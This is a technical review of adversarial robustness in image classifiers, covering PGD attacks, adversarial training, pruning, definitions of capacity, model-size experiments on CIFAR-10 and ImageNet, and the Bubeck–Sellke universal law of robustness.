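# How many parameters robust learning needs, and why robustness collapses in very sparse networks

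## Robustness, pruning and what is meant by capacity

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier, usually a neural network, to keep giving the right answer when somebody alters its input slightly to make it fail. Pruning removes weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so that the network needs less memory and arithmetic. A phone or a car with a camera may need a network that is both robust and small, but the two aims seem to conflict. Networks trained for robustness usually do better the larger they are, and networks that have lost 99% of their weights are often considerably less robust than the originals. One of several competing explanations is that a robust classifier needs some minimum number of parameters (the weights plus the few other numbers set during training) and that very sparse networks fall below it.

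### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Much of the work on pruning and robustness uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual limit lets an attacker change all of these numbers at once, each by up to 8 in either direction. Papers that rescale the colour values to run from 0 to 1, such as *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), write the same limit as 8/255, about 3% of the range. This limit uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any single value.

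Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. Reports need to name the attack because a weak one inflates the score. The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker works out which way each colour value in an image should move to raise the network's error, takes a small step that way, pulls the image back inside the limit if it has overshot, and repeats. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that one of their CIFAR-10 networks had 50.0% robust accuracy against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. Researchers now prefer AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning and gives a more reliable figure than a single attack.

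Adversarial training means training on the worst perturbation found for each example instead of on the clean example alone. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum. They averaged over every image that could turn up; for the $n$ training examples a trainer actually has, the problem reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\, \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

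Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $x_i$ the $i$-th training image, $y_i$ its correct label and $\delta_i$ the perturbation added to it. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the perturbations the attacker may use, which on CIFAR-10 are those with no entry larger than 8/255 in absolute value. The loss $L$ is higher when the network's answer is worse, and the sum divided by $n$ is the average loss. The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the perturbations that maximize the loss, and the trainer looks for the parameters that minimize the resulting average. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an attack must be run before each weight update.

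### Why a robust boundary may need more parameters

In two dimensions, the attacker can move each training point anywhere within a square centered on it. If class A has points at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and class B has one point at (2, 1), the horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. But if the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.75, the squares around the A points reach up to height 0.75 and the square around the B point reaches down to 0.25, so the line cuts through all three. No other straight line works either, because the point halfway between the tops of the two A squares, (2, 0.75), lies inside the B square. The squares do not overlap, so a robust boundary still exists, but it has to bend. The V-shaped curve $y = 2|x-2| - 1.5$ leaves the whole B square above it and both A squares below.

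A straight line takes three numbers to describe, and the V takes two lines and a rule for joining them. With a smaller limit of 0.4, a straight line would again be enough. Mądry and colleagues drew a similar picture to explain why robust classification should take a stronger classifier. The picture offers only an intuition and doesn't show how many parameters the extra bends require when the points are photographs.

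Theorists mostly work with smoothness instead of bends, because they can measure it. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes, so a small constant means a smooth function. If a network scores the right class for an image above every rival by some margin, a perturbation shorter than a certain length can't change the answer. That length is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, near that image, of the difference between the right class's score and the rival's. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) use this fact to argue the opposite of what the V suggests. They show that multiplying the sizes of the weights layer by layer gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so fewer and smaller weights ought to make a network smoother and more robust.

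The conflict is weaker than it looks. A bound on the Lipschitz constant is useful only if the network still fits the data, since a network with every weight at zero is perfectly smooth but classifies nothing. Wang and colleagues also stopped at 90% sparsity and used only PGD, so their experiments don't show what happens in very sparse networks. The hard part is being smooth while fitting the data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, under certain conditions, this takes about $nd$ parameters, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

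A network fits below the noise level when its training error is lower than the error due to the part of the labels that no function of the input could predict. If half of all annotators would call a blurred photograph a cat and the other half a dog, a network can match the recorded label only by luck or by memorising it. A data distribution satisfies isoperimetry if every smooth function is nearly constant on most of it. Formally, the chance that such a function differs from its average by a given amount shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows; high-dimensional Gaussian distributions and points spread evenly over a sphere both have this property. Effective dimension is the number of directions in which real data vary, which is usually far smaller than the number of pixels. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates only slightly above ten.

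### Pruning

A dense network is one with no weights removed. Let $p$ be the number of its parameters and $s$ the number that survive pruning. Sparsity is the fraction of weights set to zero, so at 99% sparsity one weight in a hundred survives. The mask is the pattern that says which ones: a list $m$ of $p$ zeros and ones. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of 26 pruning methods meant to preserve robustness, put the choice of mask in front of the attacker's maximum:

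$$\min_{m}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\, \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta\odot m,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i), \qquad m \text{ having at most } s \text{ ones}$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists, which removes every weight whose mask entry is zero. Trying every mask is infeasible because, for a network of 11 million weights at 99% sparsity, the number of possible masks has some 270,000 digits. Every pruning method is therefore a shortcut, and the methods differ in several ways.

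Unstructured pruning removes single weights, while structured pruning removes whole filters, the blocks of weights that each compute one output channel of a layer. In the widest layers of the network used below, one filter holds 4,608 weights. Removing filters leaves a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on any machine, whereas the scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning speed up a network only on special hardware. But unstructured pruning gives more freedom in choosing what to remove and usually loses less accuracy at the same sparsity.

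Pruning methods also differ in when they prune. The traditional order is to train the dense network adversarially, prune it, and then fine-tune it by training the remaining weights a little longer. Other methods use a short training run only to find a promising sparse subnetwork, then train that subnetwork from its starting values. A third group changes the mask and weights together throughout training, so a weight removed early can come back later.

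Pruning methods also differ in how they choose which weights to remove. The simplest criterion is magnitude, which removes the weights closest to zero on the assumption that they matter least. Many methods designed for robustness instead learn a score for each weight, adjusting the scores to keep the loss on adversarial examples low, and then remove the weights with the lowest scores. Intermediate methods penalise the weights during training, so that the less useful ones shrink, and then prune by magnitude.

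Finally, pruning methods differ in how they distribute the zeros across layers. Local pruning imposes the same sparsity on every layer. Global pruning fixes only the total sparsity, so some layers can keep a larger share of their weights than others. How much this matters depends on the layers' sizes, which vary widely in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. *Towards Generalized Entropic Sparsification for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) lists every layer of the CIFAR-10 version, which has 11,173,962 parameters. The first layer has 1,728 weights, while the three largest have 2,359,296 each, together 63% of the total. Pruning every layer equally leaves the following numbers of weights.

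| Sparsity | Whole network | First layer | Each of the three largest layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.17 million | 1,728 | 2,359,296 | 5,120 |
| 90% | 1.12 million | 173 | 235,930 | 512 |
| 95% | 0.56 million | 86 | 117,965 | 256 |
| 99% | 0.11 million | 17 | 23,593 | 51 |

At 99% sparsity, the first layer has only 17 weights for its 64 channels, so most of those channels receive no input. The final layer has about five weights left for each of the ten classes. A global method could keep the whole first layer using only 1.5% of the surviving weights. But it could also remove every weight in a small layer. This is called layer collapse, and it stops any signal from passing through the network unless a shortcut connection leads around the layer.

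These totals depend on a convention about which parameters to include. *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network* (2023) exempts biases and the batch normalisation parameters, which shift and rescale each channel, on the ground that they hardly affect the sparsity. ResNet-18 has 9,600 batch normalisation parameters, which is negligible in the dense network, but at 99% sparsity they add nearly 9% to the number of surviving weights.

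### Four meanings of capacity

"Capacity is crucial for robustness" is a common claim in this literature, and it can mean at least four things.

Capacity usually means parameter count. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) observes that many theoretical works assume capacity is proportional to this count. However, the relation depends on the architecture, and penalizing large weights can lower capacity without changing the count. A weight stored in 8 bits can hold less information than one stored in 32, so *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) treats four 8-bit weights as equal to one 32-bit weight. A pruning mask chosen using the training data also holds information about that data. The effective parameter count is the number of surviving weights, adjusted for their precision, plus the information the mask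 carries about the training data.

Capacity can also mean width, the number of channels or units in a layer. Mądry and colleagues varied capacity by doubling the number of filters on MNIST and by widening the layers tenfold on CIFAR-10, which raises width and parameter count together. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, varied width alone. They widened a ResNet-18 and set randomly chosen weights to zero, so that the number of nonzero weights stayed at 11.7 million. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy rose from 68.03% at the normal width of 64 channels to 70.66% at 181. A dense network of that width, with 90.7 million weights, reached 70.91%, so widening without adding weights gave about nine tenths of the gain. At 256 channels the sparse network's accuracy fell slightly, because having so many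 weights set to zero made it harder to train. These figures are for clean accuracy, and robust accuracy need not follow the same pattern. The distinction still matters for pruning, because removing single weights reduces the parameter count but not the nominal width, while removing filters reduces both.

More exactly, capacity can mean the number of arbitrary labels a network can memorise. *A Practical Approach to Sizing Neural Networks* (2018) describes a test that trains the network on every possible way of sorting a set of random points into two classes. Capacity is the number of points at which the network first fails on some sorting. According to *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), this number can grow at most in proportion to the parameter count. Real labels follow patterns, so a network may need fewer parameters for them than for random ones. A network can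 pass the test even if its decision boundary lies very close to the points, so passing is not evidence of robustness.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured how many examples a network can learn to fit in practice. They trained it on a small sample and, whenever it classified every example correctly, retrained it from scratch on a larger sample, until it failed. They checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, so that they would not mistake stopping too early for a lack of capacity. Networks fitted significantly fewer examples than they had parameters when the labels were random, but with the true labels, convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-18) could fit more examples than parameters. The choice of optimiser also changed the result. We therefore cannot assume that a ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity can memorise the CIFAR-10 training labels, even though it has about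 two weights for each training image.

Robust accuracy also depends on the training method, even when the final network is the same size. In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call capacity "not a one-dimensional concept". They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 and measured 51.70% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. An extra term in the training objective, which steadies learning around the most vulnerable examples, raised this to 56.05%. When they also started with narrow layers and widened them to the standard ResNet-18 size during training, it reached 56.52%. All three networks ended with the same width and parameter count.

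So a fall in robustness after pruning is not enough to tell which kind of capacity ran out. Among the ResNet-18s that Piras and colleagues tested at 99% sparsity, one pruning method left 28.95% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another left 45.50%, though both removed the same share of weights. The weaker network may have kept the wrong weights or lost the connections that carry a signal from input to output. Its training may have failed, or it may be underfitting, which means that it cannot fit even its own training data well. Both networks may also have fewer parameters than robustness requires, whichever weights the mask keeps.

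## Experiments on dense networks: adversarial training and model size

Training the same kind of network adversarially at several sizes is the most direct test of whether robustness takes more parameters. Larger networks are usually more robust, but often by only two or three percentage points for several times as many parameters. Changing the training data or objective has frequently made a bigger difference.

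### The first capacity experiments

Mądry and colleagues began with a very small network for MNIST, with a convolutional layer of two filters, another of four, and a fully connected hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and units, and trained the network at each size separately on clean digits, on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step, and on adversarial examples made with PGD. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

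Almost all the weights are in the hidden layer. Pooling shrinks the 28 by 28 image to 7 by 7, so this layer has 7 × 7 × 4 × 64, or about 12,500, weights in the smallest network. Doubling the network's width multiplies this number by four, because both the inputs and the units double. At four times the original width, the hidden layer has about 200,000 weights. At sixteen times the original width, which is the size used for the main MNIST results, it has about 3.2 million.

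The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but after PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. With ten digits, that answer is right about 10% of the time, and no attack can lower this accuracy because the output doesn't depend on the image. Bubeck and Sellke compare the experiment with their theorem and place the jump from about 10% to about 90% robust accuracy near 200,000 parameters. The parameter count roughly quadruples from one network to the next, so the true threshold could be several times lower.

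Mądry and colleagues attributed the collapse to limited capacity, arguing that a small network has to give up accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness. But the collapse could also occur if a small robust network exists and training doesn't find it. MNIST gives some reason to think so. Most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, with values close to 0 or 1, and a change of 0.3 can't move them past 0.5, so rounding every pixel would undo much of the attack. Two filters are enough to do this, since max(x − 0.3, 0) − max(x − 0.7, 0) equals 0 for x up to 0.3 and 0.4 for x from 0.7 upwards. Even the smallest network has two filters in its first layer. Grey pixels at the edges of strokes would stay open to attack, and the remaining layers would have to recognise the digits on their own, but such a network ought to do a good deal better than 10%.

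Networks trained on single-step examples failed differently. They overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces and had no robustness against PGD. Among networks trained only on clean images, larger ones resisted single-step attacks slightly better, but such attacks are a weak test, and this result doesn't show that the larger networks would have resisted PGD.

On CIFAR-10, the tenfold wider ResNet of Mądry and colleagues was more accurate than the standard one on both clean and perturbed images, but adversarial training still lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. This comparison covers only two model sizes, which is too few to reveal a threshold.

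### Deeper and wider networks

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, varied network depth on ImageNet. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points under adversarial training, but added only 0.5 points of accuracy for networks trained and tested on clean images. With clean training, accuracy stopped improving at around 200 layers, while the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks kept rising up to 638 layers, the deepest they tried. The adversarially trained 638-layer network also had 6.1 points more clean accuracy than its 152-layer counterpart. Xie and Yuille suspected that the 152-layer network was underfitting the adversarial images. Because they made the same change in depth with and without adversarial training, their experiment is unusually good evidence that robustness benefits from larger networks beyond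 what clean accuracy requires.

The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255, but had to push the network towards one randomly chosen class. This attack is easier to withstand than one that succeeds with any wrong answer, so the absolute numbers aren't comparable with the usual CIFAR-10 results.

In the same study, removing the clean images from the training batches mattered much more than model size. It raised the robust accuracy of the 152-layer network from 20.9% to 39.2%. Xie and Yuille traced the difference to batch normalisation, which relies on averages over a whole batch. Clean and adversarial images have different averages, and mixing them lowered robust accuracy. When they normalised the two kinds of image separately, the network reached 38.3% with clean images included in training.

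Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied depth and width together. They used wide ResNets, which are named by their number of layers and their width relative to a basic network. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers, ten times the basic width and 36 million parameters. They trained networks of twelve sizes on CIFAR-10 alone, and then again with 500,000 extra photographs labelled by another classifier. The table shows robust accuracy without and with the extra photographs, under a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack.

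| Layers | Width factor 10 | Width factor 15 | Width factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

The largest network has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest and is more robust by 2.4 points without the extra photographs and 2.7 points with them. Adding the photographs to the smallest network's training set made it 7.6 points more robust. The overall trend is clear, but the differences between neighbouring entries are often small enough to be due to chance. Ten runs of WRN-28-10 had a spread of ±0.23 points, and Gowal and colleagues trained the other sizes only twice each and kept the better run.

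Adding depth seems to be a better use of parameters than adding width. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 both have about 150 million parameters and take about the same time to train. WRN-46-15, the deeper network, was 0.96 points more robust without the extra photographs and 0.66 points more robust with them.

Gowal and colleagues then combined several improvements to training and went up to WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters. Without extra data, it reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 56.86% for WRN-34-20 with 186 million, a gain of a third of a point from 81 million more parameters. Leaving out weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, lowered WRN-28-10's accuracy by about five points, twice the gain from size across the whole grid.

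### Scaling laws for adversarial training

All these networks had to make do with a limited supply of images, and a large network may need more of them to show what it can do. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, got round the shortage with images from generative models. They trained eight wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images, and with few exceptions a network saw each image only once. For the best possible image quality, their fitted law has the form

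$$L(p,n)=\frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $L$ is the test loss, which combines clean and adversarial performance, $p$ is the number of parameters, and $n$ is the number of training images. The training runs determine the constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither reduces $E$.

Training takes about $7822\,pn$ arithmetic operations, so under a fixed compute budget $C$ a larger network means fewer images. Substituting $n = C/(7822\,p)$ into the law and minimising over $p$ gives a best size proportional to $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. The fitted exponent was about 0.48, so the best number of images grows with an exponent of about 0.52. With ten times the compute, both the network and the training set should become roughly three times as large. For the lowest-quality generated images, another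 fit gave an exponent of 0.73 for network size, because adding more bad images helps little.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the law on the previous record holder, a WRN-70-16 with 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Under the law, its 267 million parameters were too many for the compute used to train it. With the same training compute but more images, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%. With more compute and 500 million images, a WRN-94-16 reached 73.71%, along with 93.68% clean accuracy. Under the law, halving a network from its optimal size requires only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss, which means training on a little over twice as many images.

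More data can replace parameters only up to a point. The term $A/p^{\alpha}$ remains however large $n$ becomes, so under this law a small network never quite catches up with a large one that has enough data. The law has no threshold below which robustness collapses, partly because its formula makes the loss change smoothly with size. The smallest network in the fit also has more than 50 times as many weights as a ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, so extending the curve down to that size would be guesswork.

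The law also implies that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. To find out why, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that fooled the best network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the images no longer showed a recognisable member of the labelled class, and some clearly showed another class. A perturbation of 8/255 can evidently change what an image shows, which makes the original label wrong however many parameters the network has.

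Three people from the same team are a small sample, and the attack was designed to fool the network, not them. But if the estimate is roughly right, about ten of the 26 points that the best network still lacks have nothing to do with its capacity. Scaling alone could not realistically recover the rest, because reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

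These laws come from wide ResNets on small photographs. The exponents shouldn't be applied to language models, where an attacker changes words and the training data and task are different.

### Wider networks can be less stable

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) separated these two requirements in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* They defined perturbation stability as the share of images that meet the second requirement, whether the network's answer is right or wrong, so a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable.

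Adversarial training can put more or less weight on stability. Wu and colleagues wrote its objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\big(L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)-L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The second term measures how much the attacker can raise the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this regularisation. At $\lambda=1$ the two clean losses cancel, leaving the objective that Mądry and colleagues used. TRADES, a popular variant, compares the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images instead of the two losses. Researchers had usually tuned $\lambda$ for TRADES on a small network, settled on 6 and kept that value for much wider networks.

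The table gives the TRADES results for 34-layer wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with robustness measured by 20-step PGD.

| Width factor | Clean accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust accuracy at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

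At $\lambda=6$, clean accuracy rises with width while stability falls, and the widest network is no more robust than the one half as wide. When $\lambda$ is tuned for each network, the widest is more robust by 0.8 points. Tuning mattered even more with the original form of adversarial training, where raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78%, and 2 was the highest value Wu and colleagues tried. An experiment that keeps $\lambda$ fixed while the network grows can therefore make size look less useful than it is. The grid from Gowal and colleagues has this weakness, since they trained all twelve sizes with the same objective.

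Wider networks may be less stable because their loss changes faster near an input. Wu and colleagues prove that, in a fully connected network of width $m$ and depth $H$ whose weights stay close to their starting values, this rate of change is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$. This upper limit grows with width, but that doesn't prove that the actual rate does. Their measurements are more convincing, because the largest rate of change that PGD could find during training was generally higher in wider networks.

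Tuning $\lambda$ also helped against AutoAttack, a stronger attack. A WRN-34-10 with a raised $\lambda$ reached 54.73% accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the standard TRADES network of the same size. With extra photographs and a suitable $\lambda$, doubling the width of a WRN-28-10 raised robust accuracy from 60.02% to 61.84%. The instability of wide networks therefore seems to be a reason to train them differently, and only weakly supports making them smaller.

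The narrowest network has a little under half a million parameters, about as many as remain in a ResNet-18 at 96% sparsity. That is about a hundredth of the 46 million in WRN-34-10, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. This network still reached 76% clean accuracy and almost 48% robust accuracy against PGD. Dense networks of that size clearly don't show the collapse that Mądry and colleagues saw on MNIST, although they are several points less robust than networks ten times wider.

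### Where the parameters sit

Removing parameters from the right part of a network can even improve its robustness. A wide ResNet has three stages. As the image shrinks from one stage to the next, the number of channels doubles, so the last stage of WRN-34-10 holds about three quarters of the weights. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave each stage one, three, five, seven or nine blocks of layers and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10.

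The standard network, with five blocks in every stage, ranked 45th. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last, and half as many parameters as the standard one. Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than others with over 80 million, and among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy differed by up to six points depending on how the blocks were arranged. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages always lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

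Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it and removed more weights. Huang and colleagues reduced its width factor from 10 to 4, which cut the standard network from 46 million parameters to 17 million and raised its robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from about 52% to 54.99%. But removing the last stage altogether left the network two points less robust than the standard one.

Size still helped once the shape was right. Huang and colleagues kept the proportions of the 17-million-parameter network and scaled all its widths up and down:

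| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

Most of the gain comes from increasing the network from one million parameters to four million, and the last 30 million add almost nothing. The network with 4.27 million parameters also beats the standard network with more than ten times as many.

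Huang and colleagues explain the pattern by smoothness. For a network with random Gaussian weights they derive an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant:

$$\prod_{j}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. Narrower layers and fewer of them lower the bound. It doesn't explain why only the last stage benefits, however, since narrowing any layer lowers the product, and trained weights aren't random. When they measured how fast the outputs of trained networks could change, narrowing the first stage made that stage smoother but not the whole network. Narrowing the last stage made the whole network smoother. They conjecture that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

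The rearranged network's advantage shrinks under a stronger attack. At nearly equal size (66 million and 68 million parameters), it led by 2.3 points against 20-step PGD but by only 0.9 points under AutoAttack (50.03% versus 49.18%). PGD results can be much more misleading than this. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with another variant of adversarial training, and it scored 71.08% against 20-step PGD but 60.63% against their stronger attacks. The search over 125 arrangements used only PGD, so its exact ranking is not very reliable.

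The search also used the original objective with $\lambda=1$, the setting in which Wu and colleagues found wide networks at a disadvantage. A smaller last stage may partly make up for too little regularisation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rearranged network still led by 1.6 points under AutoAttack with TRADES.

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) noted that studies of architecture had rarely held size constant. They compared components at fixed parameter budgets and drew up 18 design rules, which they used to build a family of robust networks of different sizes. Near the top of the CIFAR-10 rankings, however, changes to architecture have helped little. Bartoldson and colleagues report that changes to the layout of a wide ResNet had raised the earlier record from 70.69% to 71.07%. This was a smaller gain than they got from using a smaller network and more images.

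### Data, compute and ease of training

Extra training data can outweigh a large difference in model size. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained with 500,000 extra photographs, reached 62.80% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their WRN-70-16, which has more than seven times as many parameters, reached only 57.20% without extra photographs. When both networks had extra photographs, the larger one did better, reaching 65.88%.

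The rankings on RobustBench, a public list of models tested with AutoAttack, show the same mixture. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on its CIFAR-10 list for the 8/255 limit, all published between 2018 and 2024. In June 2026 the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). It has roughly 365 million parameters, assuming that going from 82 to 94 layers adds as many as going from 70 to 82. A WRN-70-16 ranked fifth, but a WRN-28-10, with about a tenth as many parameters as the leader, ranked ninth, and another WRN-70-16 ranked only 43rd. A ResNet-18 variant on the list, similar in size to the networks that most pruning studies start with, reaches 58.63% robust accuracy after training on 100 million extra generated images, which is higher than the 267-million-parameter network of Gowal and colleagues reached without extra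 data.

A leaderboard doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because its entries also differ in data, training method and compute. Teams with the most compute tend to train the largest networks.

Even the controlled experiments change several things at once. A larger network uses more compute when every network goes through the training images the same number of times. On the same hardware, Gowal and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to train WRN-28-10 and five hours to train WRN-46-15. Training the small network for longer doesn't make the comparison fair. When they doubled its training time on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 50.16%, because the network kept improving on its training images but got worse on new ones. Extra compute helps a small network only if it also gets new images, as in the scaling-law experiments.

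Width and parameter count are just as hard to separate, because none of these studies measured robust accuracy in a test like that of Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, who varied width with the parameter count fixed. The depth experiments keep width fixed, but a deeper network performs more successive operations as well as having more weights.

These studies also mostly report accuracy on test images. A network can have low test accuracy because it is too small to fit its adversarial training examples, or because it fits them but fails to generalise. One would naturally add parameters to fix the first problem, and add data or strengthen regularisation to fix the second. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem is about fitting the training data smoothly, so test accuracy alone can neither confirm nor refute it.

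Ease of optimisation is the hardest explanation to rule out. Extra parameters may be necessary to represent a robust classifier, or they may only help training find one that a smaller network could also represent. The constant predictions of the small MNIST networks are consistent with both possibilities, as is the underfitting that Xie and Yuille suspected on ImageNet. Training small networks from scratch can't distinguish between the two, so a better test is to start from a large network that is already robust, remove most of its weights and measure how much robustness the remaining network can keep.

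## The universal law of robustness: smooth fitting needs about nd parameters

Fitting $n$ examples normally takes about $n$ parameters, one for each equation to satisfy. Bubeck and Sellke prove that fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters when the labels are noisy and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. They call this the universal law of robustness because it covers almost any model whose output changes gradually with its parameters, including deep networks. If a class of functions has too few parameters, none of its functions is both smooth and accurate on the training data, so no training method will find one. Training experiments cannot rule out small networks in this way.

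### The theorem

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers and each label lies between −1 and 1, so a two-class problem can use −1 for one class and 1 for the other. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance that remains in the label once we know the input. It is also the lowest mean squared error that any function can reach on new data. Suppose a function $f$ gets its training error below this level by a margin $\varepsilon$. Then, with high probability over the draw of the training examples,

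$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$, with Euclidean distance between inputs, and $\tilde\Omega$ means "at least of this order", ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The statement holds for every function in the class at once, so it applies however training picks one.

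With $p=n$, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order $\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. With $p=nd$, the bound no longer grows with $n$ or $d$. Solving the bound for $p$ shows that a function with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ needs at least on the order of $(\varepsilon/\sigma)^2\,nd/L^2$ parameters.

The factor $\varepsilon/\sigma$ can greatly change the number of parameters needed. Suppose the image determines the class, but 10% of the labels flip at random. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is then 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. A network that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, has $\varepsilon=\sigma^2$, so it needs about $\sigma^2 nd/L^2$ parameters. If only 1% of the labels flip, the noise level is about 0.04 and the network needs about one ninth as many parameters.

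### What the assumptions do

The first assumption is that every weight is at most polynomially large in $n$ and $d$. Without some limit on size, a single weight can hold any amount of information. For example, one could number all the smooth functions (up to some accuracy) and use the chosen function's number as the model's only parameter.

Bubeck and Sellke show that networks can use the same loophole. They build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter and divide the sphere of inputs into $2^d$ cells according to the signs of the coordinates. If $n$ is at most $2^d/100$, most training points are alone in their cells. There are $2^{2^d}$ ways to assign −1 or 1 to the cells, and the parameter selects one that suits the training labels. The network gets at least three quarters of a set of random labels right with a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$, whereas the law with $p=1$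 would require about $\sqrt{nd}$, which can be exponentially large in $d$. But it needs a parameter as large as $2^{2^d}$, which already has 309 digits when $d$ is 10. It also needs an activation function too complicated for Bubeck and Sellke to write down.

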